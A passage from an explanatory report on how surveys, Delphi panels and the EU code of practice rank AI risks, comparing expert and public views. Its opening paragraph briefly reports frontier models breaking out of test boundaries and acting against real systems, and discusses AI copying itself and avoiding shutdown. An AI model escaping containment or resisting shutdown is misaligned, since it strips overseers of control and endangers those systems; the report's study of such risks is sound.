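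The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models broke out of their test boundaries and acted against real systems. These incidents fall short of the crux but come close enough that it would be worth asking the 22 participants again.

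Most of the remaining disagreement was about longer-term expectations and general outlook. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of doom usually fail, so they wanted strong evidence before accepting a high estimate of the risk. The concerned group thought building something more capable than people was dangerous enough in itself to put the burden of proof on those who expected it to go well.

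### What another Delphi round could change

Differences in knowledge are the easiest to reduce. If a biologist on a panel knows how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen, and a machine-learning researcher knows how quickly models are improving at laboratory tasks, each has information the other needs. Dalkey's experiments suggest that circulating such facts works better than circulating opinions.

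Another round can also expose differences in time horizon. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such outcomes at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. So some of the apparent conflict over AI risk is about when harm will come and how severe it will be. The researchers changed the period and the outcomes together, so the effect of the horizon alone is unclear. A Delphi organiser can avoid the problem by asking everyone about two or three fixed periods.

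Disagreement about what counts as evidence is much harder to resolve. By the end, the 22 participants understood each other's standards of proof but still kept their own. More rounds could at least produce an agreed list of future test results or incidents that would change each side's views, and the organisers could check a few years later whether any had occurred.

Repeated rounds work poorly for questions about values. In the national-security survey, 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Two officials who both estimate 3 percent can still disagree about whether that is tolerable, and seeing the panel's median gives neither a reason to change their view. A policy Delphi suits value questions better.

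Adding rounds to a Delphi study cannot correct for self-selection, which happens before the first round. Organisers have to deal with it during recruitment, for example by drawing names at random from the membership lists of several professions. They can also publish each profession's answers separately, because a single average over economists, virologists and machine-learning researchers depends on how many of each replied.

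## AI in surveys of business and policy leaders

Governments hear about AI risk from business and policy leaders as well as from economists, security officials and AI researchers. Several large organisations run annual surveys of how company directors, officials and risk managers perceive a range of risks, including AI. In the latest editions, AI ranks anywhere from 1st to 30th, mostly because the organisers worded their questions and lists differently.

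### How the World Economic Forum ranks risks

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, bases its risk report on a survey of its network in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, it collected 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, blank forms and any that took less than two minutes.

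Respondents work from a fixed list of 33 global risks, meaning events or conditions that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, people or natural resources. They first pick the one risk they think most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year, and the organisers count the picks. They then rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the organisers average the ratings. The 1,105 people who answered this part could also name a risk missing from the list.

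The current-year question is about likelihood and makes respondents choose among risks. The severity question lets them rate every risk highly, and it asks for the "likely impact" of each risk without asking separately how likely the risk is. A respondent who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible but improbable could reasonably answer 7 or 2.

| Question | AI | Misinformation | Cyber insecurity |
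|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 | 8th (4%) | 5th (7%) | 9th (3%) |
| Severity over two years | 30th | 2nd | 6th |
| Severity over ten years | 5th | 4th | 8th |

AI ranks 8th for 2026 but 30th for a two-year period that includes 2026. The 2026 ranking counts how many respondents picked each risk, while the two-year ranking averages severity ratings, so a risk that a few people fear most can rank high on the first and low on the second. Suppose 4 people in 100 pick AI and rate its severity 7, and the other 96 rate it 3. AI's average severity is then 3.16. A risk that nobody picks but everybody rates 4 would rank above AI on severity and last on picks.

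AI's 8th place also depended on about 50 of the 1,302 respondents (4 percent). Seven other risks got 2 percent each, so if half of those 50 had picked something else, AI would have dropped to somewhere between 10th and 17th.

### AI's place since it became a separate item

In the World Economic Forum's 2022 edition, the closest item to AI in the top ten was "adverse tech advances", which ranked 8th over ten years (*Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, 2026). "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" became a separate item in the 2024 edition. It ranked 6th over ten years in 2024 and 2025, and 5th in 2026. The more noticeable change is in the current-year list, where AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026.

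Some press reports described a much bigger rise. In *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, Brewer and Handley (2026) wrote for CNBC that AI had moved from 30th among short-term risks "as of last year" to 5th among long-term risks in the latest ranking. Both rankings come from the same edition and use ratings that the same people gave in the same few weeks of 2025. Other outlets reported the two horizons correctly but still described the difference as movement. Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* called it a "leap" from 30th to 5th, and Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) described AI as "surging".

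The mistake is easy to make because the Forum describes AI in its key findings as the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time" (World Economic Forum). "Over time" means from one time horizon to the other. AI rose one place from the previous edition.

Respondents expected nearly every risk to grow more severe over ten years, and AI to overtake most of the others. But AI's rise is less exceptional than the coverage implied. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, from 26th over two years to 2nd over ten, while AI climbs 25. The average severity score for biodiversity loss also rises more than any other risk's (World Economic Forum).

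### AI harms under other names

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents may see its risks as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict or misinformation.

The second reason is plausible because the list has separate items for many harms that AI can contribute to. A respondent who worries about election deepfakes can rate misinformation, and one who worries about AI-written malware can rate cyber insecurity. Unemployment, surveillance, online harms and the concentration of strategic technologies also have their own items. Someone who has rated all of these may have little left to put under "adverse outcomes of AI" except less familiar dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems.

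The current-year question gives each person one vote, so splitting AI-related risks into separate categories can lower AI's rank. AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity together got about 14 percent of the picks, level with armed conflict in second place. That is an upper limit on AI's share, because much misinformation and cybercrime doesn't involve AI. Depending on how the organisers define the categories, the same answers could rank AI anywhere from 8th to about 2nd.

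The severity ratings work differently, because a respondent can give both AI and misinformation a 7. Respondents who counted AI-made falsehoods under both headings would be unlikely to rate AI much lower than misinformation unless they thought AI contributed little to the problem. AI's 30th place suggests that most respondents either counted each harm only once or thought AI's contribution was small.

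Counting AI harms under other risks cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the list of risks is the same for both horizons. AI's 5th place over ten years makes sense only if respondents also expect new AI harms to arrive later. An earlier survey, United Nations (2024), supports this. In that survey, 84 percent of respondents said that misinformation was already doing harm on a global scale, while 42 percent expected AI and other frontier technologies to cause significant harm within the next one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk in that period.

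The Forum could test how much its categories affect AI's ranking by giving a random half of its respondents a definition of the AI item that names deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking. If that half ranked AI much higher over the two-year horizon than the other half did, the label would account for much of the low ranking.

### AXA's experts put AI first

In October 2026 the French insurer AXA published the 13th edition of its yearly risk survey. AI and big data topped the experts' ranking for the first time, ahead of climate change, after placing fourth in 2025. Among the general public, AI rose from seventh to second, behind climate change, according to the *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) by Ipsos, which ran the survey.

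AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Respondents ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. Ipsos surveyed people for the previous edition between 14 May and 19 June 2025.

Of the 3,595 people surveyed as experts in 2025, 82 percent worked at AXA, mostly in risk management, and the rest came from its professional networks, mainly in financial services (Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025)). AXA sent the survey link to its own community, and the outsiders were mainly clients and brokers, as Ipsos' *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) explains. These respondents know a lot about insurance, but few are likely to know much about how AI systems fail, and those who work at AXA receive the same internal briefings.

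The list of risks also changed, from 25 in 2025 to 20 in 2026. AXA added social fragmentation, so it must have dropped or merged at least six of the old risks. This change can't by itself explain AI's rise, because AI overtook climate change and geopolitical instability, which ranked first and second among the experts in 2025 and are both still on the list.

Of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks, 54 percent considered it a rapidly emerging risk and 9 percent thought public authorities were well prepared for it. In Europe, 3 percent thought authorities were well prepared. These percentages exclude experts who did not rank AI highly, and experts who trust the authorities to handle AI have less reason to rank it highly. The experts also had little confidence in governments' preparedness generally. Only 13 percent thought the authorities were well prepared for climate change, which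 governments have been negotiating about for decades.

### The United Nations and Allianz

The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its Global Risk Report 2026, published in September. The respondents came from governments, business, civil society and the UN system. They rated 28 risks on how likely and how severe each is, how soon it might happen and how ready multilateral institutions such as the UN are to deal with it.

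The UN combines likelihood and severity into a single importance score. In the first edition, with data from 2024, "AI and frontier tech" ranked 17th with a score of 31.0, and a separate item for technology-driven power concentration ranked 19th with 30.8 (United Nations). Scores ranged from 37.2 for failure to act on climate change to 23.4 for an event in space, and the tenth-ranked risk scored 32.6, which was 1.6 points above AI. AI ranked in the top ten among respondents in eastern and south-eastern Asia, and in north Africa and western Asia.

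In the 2026 edition, climate inaction still ranks first, and concern about AI and frontier technologies, including power concentration, "rose sharply" (United Nations). For preparedness, AI and frontier technologies rank 24th of 28 risks and power concentration ranks 22nd, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). AI ranked 21st in the 2024 data. A lower rank means that institutions are less prepared for a risk, not that they are less concerned about it.

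The German insurer Allianz asks about a narrower topic, risks to businesses. In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), AI rose from tenth in 2025 to second, with 32 percent of responses, behind cyber incidents (42 percent) and ahead of business interruption (29 percent). AI ranked second in every region except Europe, where it ranked third. The survey's 3,338 respondents, from 97 countries and territories, could each choose up to three risks per industry.

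Close to half of respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and about a fifth thought the opposite. Many must therefore have named AI as a leading risk while expecting to gain from it. This attitude is normal for a company adopting a new technology, but a ranking of risks cannot show it.

### Why the places differ

| Survey | What respondents did | AI item on the list | AI's place |
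|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Picked one risk for the current year | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum, two years | Rated severity | The same | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum, ten years | Rated severity | The same | 5th of 33 |
| AXA, experts, 2026 | Ranked risks over five to ten years | AI and big data | 1st of 20 |
| AXA, public, 2026 | The same | The same | 2nd of 20 |
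| United Nations, 2024 data | Rated likelihood and severity | AI and frontier tech | 17th of 28 |
| United Nations, 2026 | Rated preparedness | AI and frontier technologies | 24th of 28 |
| Allianz Commercial, 2026 | Picked up to three business risks per industry | Artificial intelligence | 2nd |

The time horizon has the clearest effect on AI's rank. The Forum's respondents ranked the same item 30th over the shorter horizon and 5th of 33 over ten years. The ten-year question matches AXA's period of five to ten years fairly well. AXA's experts answered in May and June 2025, and the Forum's respondents answered that August and September. AXA's group ranked AI 4th of 25, close to the Forum's ten-year result, although AXA's group was largely the insurer's staff and the Forum's came from governments, universities and companies. Who answers therefore seems to matter less when the date and horizon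 match.

Respondents to AXA's survey ranked AI first a year later. The Forum's next survey will show whether its network now ranks AI higher too.

Wording explains much of the contrast between Allianz's results and the Forum's two-year list. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026 Executive Presentation* (2026) shows that the examples printed beside the survey's AI item included implementation problems, liability exposure and misinformation. A manager worried about AI-made falsehoods could therefore choose AI on the Allianz form, while the obvious choice on the Forum's form was misinformation. The two surveys also differ in how severe a harm must be to count. A chatbot that promises customers refunds its company never offered is a real problem for the company, but not a global crisis.

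The UN's label covers other frontier technologies as well as AI, which should broaden the item's appeal. But it excludes concentration of power, which ranked near the top in the 272-expert Delphi study. The UN lists that as a separate risk, so it competes with AI for places in the ranking.

An item's rank also depends on how many items the survey lists and how it divides up other subjects. Ranking 17th of 28 is equivalent to ranking about 20th of 33, so readers need to know the length of each list to compare ranks across surveys. The Forum has separate items for extreme weather and for critical change to Earth systems, which rank 1st and 3rd over ten years, while AXA has a single item for climate change. If the Forum merged its two items, AI would probably move up from 5th to 4th even if no respondent changed an answer.

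Survey results also depend on how many risks respondents may choose. Allianz lets them name more than one, but the Forum allows only one, so a Forum respondent who fears both hackers and AI has to leave one out. This helps to explain why AI got 32 percent in the Allianz survey and 4 percent in the Forum's.

### What the surveys measure

These surveys mostly measure what leaders are paying attention to. The World Economic Forum states in its preface that its report "does not offer predictions". Climate change topped AXA's list every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic (Ipsos). In the UN's 2026 survey, the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk (United Nations). Nothing since Covid-19 has made another pandemic that much less likely, but people are paying less attention to it.

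Natural catastrophes fell to fifth place in the Allianz ranking for 2026, partly because of a quieter hurricane season in 2025, according to Allianz Commercial. Brewer and Handley report that insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2025 still reached an estimated 107 billion dollars, the sixth year in a row above 100 billion. If one mild season can change the ranking of a risk with a century of loss records, a year of news about new AI models can also change the ranking of AI.

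Attention is still worth measuring because it affects what organisations do. The United Nations argues that perceptions shape priorities and determine how much support a policy gets. It used its survey to identify 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important but poorly prepared for. They included cybersecurity breakdown, misinformation, technology-driven power concentration and AI, which ranked only 17th for importance. A company board can similarly use a ranking as a reason to check whether its own list of risks includes AI. The ranking would be a poor guide to how much to spend, since it contains no estimate of loss.

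The sponsors also have uses for the results. AXA and Allianz sell insurance, and the Forum's long-standing partners on its report are the insurer Zurich and the insurance broker Marsh. When the 2026 report came out, Marsh's chief executive told CNBC that regulators should let insurance rates reflect the underlying risk, citing California's wildfires as an example. An insurer gains when the public worries about a new kind of risk, and it decides which risks the survey lists. This doesn't mean that the companies bias the answers, and the Forum publishes its method in detail.

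Insurers also have claims records, which the other organisers lack. Allianz's *AI Risk* concedes that on today's claims data AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss, even though it came second in the company's survey. Allianz thinks that losses will rise, because they usually lag behind the adoption of a technology, and that the claims data understate AI's part in current losses, since investigators often cannot prove that a criminal used AI to write a phishing email or clone a voice. Its claims specialist Michael Daum describes AI as often "an aggravating factor" rather than the direct cause. An insurer is likely to record such a loss as fraud or a cyberattack, so its claims files have the same problem as the Forum's list of 33 risks.

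## How expert and public rankings differ

In AXA's 2026 survey, the insurer's experts ranked AI as the top risk, while the public put climate change ahead of it. But the survey treats AI as a single risk. To find out whether both groups fear the same things about AI, researchers have to give them the same list of AI harms.

Experts and the public can differ in how worried they are (level) or in how they rank the risks (order). Suppose experts rate their concern about fraud, biased hiring and job loss at 3, 2 and 1 out of 5, and the public rates them at 5, 4 and 3. The public is more worried about all three harms, but both groups rank them in the same order. If the public had answered 1, 2 and 3, the two groups would be equally worried on average but would rank the harms in opposite orders. The level matters most to a legislator deciding how strictly to regulate AI, while the order matters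 most to a regulator deciding what to work on first.

Researchers usually report differences in how high experts and the public rate AI risks overall. In the 2024 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 US voters, voters thought the risks in 18 scenarios were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by national governments or companies. Voters could have rated every scenario higher and still ranked the scenarios much as the experts did.

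### Seven concerns in the United States

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Both groups were surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, some of which covered policy and ethics. Pew weighted the public sample to match the US adult population, but it had no reliable figures on AI experts to weight against, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

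Both groups rated their concern about the same seven harms. The table adds the shares who were "extremely" and "very" concerned in the Pew Research Center's full results and ranks the harms within each group.

| Concern | Public | Experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% (1st) | 65% (2nd) | 13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% (2nd) | 59% (3rd) | 11 |
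| People getting inaccurate information | 66% (3rd) | 70% (1st) | −4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% (4th) | 52% (5th) | 6 |
| Less connection between people | 57% (5th) | 37% (6th) | 20 |
| Job loss | 56% (6th) | 25% (7th) | 31 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% (7th) | 55% (4th) | 0 |

Experts and the public differ most in their level of concern about job loss, but they rank it only one place apart. They are equally concerned about bias but rank it three places apart, the largest difference in rank for any item. The public was about 11 points more concerned on average, so equal concern about bias means that the public worried less about it than about most other items. However, the public's last four concerns are within three points of each other, so bias is nearly tied for fourth place. The experts' ratings of these four items are more spread out, which is a clearer difference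 between the groups than the rank of bias.

The same three harms lead both lists. The University College London team also found that AI researchers and the British public share many concerns. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, privacy came first for both US adults and a non-scientific sample of experts.

Pew's list includes neither weapons nor loss of control. Pew did ask both groups how likely AI is to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, and 35 percent of the public and 20 percent of the experts thought it extremely or very likely. That question can't be ranked with the other seven because it measures likelihood and they measure concern.

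The data are also more than two years old. AI World's article on Stanford's AI Index Report 2026 still credits Pew for the comparison of expert and public expectations.

### Seventy-one statements in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote a much longer list, with 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI determines warfare". About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, each rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

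The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. The public's average rating for risk was 35, against 19 for the experts. For usefulness, the public averaged −5 and the experts 15. The two groups were much closer in how they ordered the statements. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. For risk, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.8. The table shows the risk ratings for seven of the statements, with each statement's rank among the 71.

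| Within ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 78 (1st) | 68 (1st) |
| determines warfare | 72 (3rd) | 66 (3rd) |
| independently writes news | 70 (4th) | 50 (14th) |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 (7th) | 38 (35th) |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 (18th) | 57 (8th) |
| administers justice in legal matters | 40 (21st) | 65 (4th) |
| destroys humanity | 31 (23rd) | 42 (28th) |

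The two top-ten lists share five statements. Differences in individual ranks are less certain, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, and an average of so few answers could easily be off by 20 points. More than half of the experts described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts.

Human extinction probably ranked low in risk because many experts didn't expect it to happen. They rated it the least likely of all 71 developments, at −76. The public rated its likelihood at −20, higher than that of AI creating many jobs (−31).

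### How each group trades risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much each group's overall judgment depends on risk and on benefit. With all ratings on the scale from −100 to 100, their results amount to two formulas:

- Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

A point of benefit counted about three times as much as a point of risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more, perhaps because familiarity with AI makes it less frightening.

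This difference in weights explains very little of the gap in overall value, where the experts averaged −4 and the public −20. The gap exists mainly because the groups see different amounts of risk and benefit in AI. Putting the experts' average ratings for risk and benefit into the public's formula gives about 0, close to the experts' own −4. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −20, the same as the public's own average.

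The difference in risk weights also nearly disappears (0.48 for experts and 0.50 for the public) when the researchers analyse averages for each statement instead of for each person. Rankings compare statements, so the per-statement analysis is more relevant.

### Matched questions on AI that can feel

Researchers have also asked both groups about more speculative risks. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public rated the same statements about how developers should treat AI systems that might have subjective experiences. A positive average means that a group tended to agree with a statement.

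| Developers should… | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| implement safeguards now | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| actively try to build such systems | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| actively try to avoid building them | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| never build them | −0.70 | 0.20 |

Both groups put safeguards first, and the public was more cautious on every statement. But they ordered the other three statements differently. Researchers put trying to build such systems second, while the public put it last. These are policy preferences, so they don't show which group thinks harm is more likely.

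### Knowledge

The most common explanation for such gaps is that the public knows less about AI, and Pew's survey results on jobs partly support it. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public was apparently less worried because it had a lower opinion of the technology. Only 19 percent of the public thought that today's AI drives better than people who drive for a living, compared with 51 percent of experts. On cashiers, where self-checkout is familiar to everyone, 73 percent of each group expected fewer jobs.

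Evidence suggests that people worry more about catastrophic AI risk after learning about it, so ignorance is probably not the main cause of their worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards, and people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, but the two figures are not directly comparable because people who attend a talk on extinction are hardly typical of the public, and the survey question did not assume unimpeded development.

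Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Field likewise found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. So the kind of knowledge people have probably matters more than the amount. People who study how models work may come to trust them more than people who study how models fail.

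Experts are laypeople outside their own specialities, where they may think of a risk because it is in the news. Saeri and colleagues suggest this is one reason their panel's top concerns differed from its severity ratings.

### Trust and exposure

Experts and the public differ much less in their trust in institutions than in their views on job loss, where the gap was 31 points. In Pew's survey, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. For companies' responsible use of AI, the shares were 59 and 55 percent. Experts differed more among themselves, with 60 percent of those at universities lacking confidence in companies, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. A panel recruited mostly from companies will therefore trust companies more.

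Experts and the public differ far more in what they expect to gain or lose from AI. Seventy-six percent of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. People who build or study AI for a living can reasonably expect to profit from its spread, while a call-centre worker may expect to lose a job to it.

The makeup of the expert sample also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Women were more worried than men about losing human connection in both groups. Yet only 45 percent of female experts were highly concerned, compared with 52 percent of men among the public.

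### Dread and fairness

Psychologists who study risk offer a different explanation. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The members believed nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they ranked it first for other reasons, including the possibility of a disaster.

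The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths fairly closely. Lay rankings also reflected dread, the fear that a hazard could be catastrophic and that people cannot control or escape it. Dread includes a judgment about fairness, because people object more to a danger when others impose it on them and get the benefits. A person who considers these things can rank a hazard differently from an expert without getting any facts wrong.

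Some of the German results fit this account. The public ranked an AI that humans can no longer control ten places higher than the experts did. It also ranked an AI judge 17 places higher, and a defendant cannot opt out of a court. The account fits fairness less well, at least where discrimination is concerned. Experts ranked AI's favouring of certain groups 7th, while the public ranked it 35th, and Pew's experts also ranked bias higher than the public did. Experts may know more cases of biased systems, or the public may think about fairness mainly in terms of jobs and power. Neither team asked about dread directly, so these explanations are only guesses.

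General feelings about AI also affect the ratings. In the German survey, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, so the stronger link among the public suggests that many of them were partly rating how much they liked AI.

### Whether the public should correct experts or set the weights

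One view is that a public ranking is evidence about the risks themselves and should be used to correct the experts' ranking. The public bears most of the harm and knows things that machine-learning researchers don't, such as how a benefits office treats people who dispute a computer's decision. Brauner and colleagues warn that if experts alone design AI, people may have to adapt to systems built around the experts' priorities. They want the public to take part in developing and governing AI, but they also recommend more public education.

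The other view is that experts should estimate how likely and how harmful each risk is, and the public should decide how much each kind of harm counts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work in 2002, argued that laypeople's factual mistakes often explain why they disagree with experts, and that policy should not follow those mistakes. This division is easy to arrange in a multi-criteria method, where a sample of citizens could set the weights and an expert panel could supply the scores.

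Under this division, the experts' scores for harm would still depend on their own views of what counts as harm. The swapped formulas also suggest that changing the weights alone would do little to reduce disagreement between the German groups. They differ mostly in their scores for risk and benefit, which this division would leave to the experts.

Experts and the public disagree about different things for different risks. The experts in Germany gave a somewhat higher likelihood than the public to AI destroying many jobs, and the two groups rated the risk almost equally (46 and 49). But the experts judged the outcome about neutral overall, at 3, while the public rated it −34. More employment data would not settle this disagreement, and there is no reason to prefer the experts' opinion on whether the job losses would be bad. Both groups expected self-driving cars, but the experts rated their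 risk at −11 and the public rated it at 36. Crash records can show which group is closer to the truth.

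## How negotiated processes fixed official lists of AI risks

A survey can leave disagreements between experts and the public unresolved, but a regulator that wants companies to act on AI risks needs a single list. In the EU, the companies that would have to follow the list helped negotiate it, and they were free not to sign the result. To stay on the list, a risk therefore had to worry experts, fit a legal definition, and be something companies could test for and reduce.

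### The legal basis

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on providers (the companies that develop and release models) whose general-purpose AI poses "systemic risks", including assessing and reducing those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products other companies build on the model.

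Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Older models also cause several of these harms, but the Act's definition seems to limit systemic risks to dangers that only the most advanced models create. Both sides in the later dispute could therefore quote the Act.

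*Article 56* required the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to help draw up codes of practice that would identify the type and nature of these risks. Under *Recital 116*, the codes should also help establish a risk taxonomy. *Article 56* set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. A company that blocked the code therefore risked getting rules it had no part in writing.

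### Who took part and who decided

Nearly one thousand stakeholders, including AI companies, rights holders, academics and civil-society groups, joined the process, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with systemic risk. The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

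The chairs published three drafts before the final text. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The same team published *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. An initial consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The chairs also held meetings with member states and the European Parliament, and workshops for providers. They mention no separate workshops for civil society in their published summary of the process.

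The chairs read the comments, wrote the next draft and added short notes explaining the main changes, without a vote by participants. They did not publish how many submissions supported each change, so an outsider cannot tell whether 30 or 300 of the 336 respondents wanted a given risk removed. Delphi organisers also control the feedback, but they publish ratings and, if they follow good practice, a consensus threshold. The chairs wrote both the questions and the list, and had no ratings or consensus threshold.

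### Which risks stayed on the list

The table follows some of the risks through the four texts. The final column comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
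| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Merged into loss of oversight | Merged into loss of control | Merged into loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Conditional | To consider |
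| Loss of privacy | Example | To consider | Conditional | To consider |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Open question | To consider | Conditional | To consider |
| Major accidents | Example | To consider | Conditional | To consider |
| Environmental harm | Example | To consider | Conditional | To consider |
| Loss of human agency | Example | To consider | Not named | Not named |
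| Reliance on a few models | Not named | To consider | Not named | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | To consider |

"Required" means every company that signs must treat the risk as systemic. "Example" marks risks that the first draft suggested companies might add. "To consider" means a company must think about the risk when it looks for further systemic risks. "Conditional" means that, under the third draft, a company had to select the risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee it.

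Critics slightly overstated the change when they called the conditional risks optional. A company would have had to assess any such risk that it foresaw and found specific to advanced capabilities, but it would have made both judgments itself.

The list of required risks shrank from six to five and then to four. The first reduction was mostly editorial, because the chairs moved automated AI research into the category of loss of human oversight. The second removed large-scale discrimination.

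Some entries stayed on the list but changed in content. In the first draft, the entry on manipulation also covered misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation" of knowledge. The final entry covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A chatbot that mistakenly gives millions of people wrong medical advice would fit the first version better than the final one. False information from AI ranked fifth for severity in the 272-expert Delphi study, but the final Code mentions false content only among the risks to consider.

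The risk of losing human agency, one of the leading threats in the survey of US security practitioners, disappeared from the examples. A company could still raise it under "society as a whole", but nothing in the list would prompt the company to do so.

### The criteria behind the selection

The second draft described how the chairs chose the required risks. They started with the legal definition and then considered the nature of the harm, such as whether it arrives quickly, sets off chain reactions, is hard to reverse, or can be caused on a large scale by a few people. These criteria suit an engineered virus better than biased hiring, which usually does harm through many separate decisions over a long time.

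The chairs also asked whether a risk was recognised in major international documents, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether somebody had already shown how to assess parts of it. These practical tests make sense for a code that companies must carry out, since there is little use in requiring them to measure something nobody can measure. But the tests favour risks that companies have already chosen to study. If developers have spent years testing whether models help with weapons and little time testing their effects on human agency, the risk to human agency may fail tests that the weapons risk passes, even if experts consider both serious.

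One of the international documents was the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. A risk appearing in both texts is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

The chairs explained that the third draft dropped the practical tests because these might change and might depend on each company's situation. They kept the focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, a criterion that discrimination did not meet.

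### The dispute over discrimination

Civil-society groups had complained about the balance of risks from the start. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) argued that the first draft, which still included large-scale discrimination as a required risk, neglected well-evidenced harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

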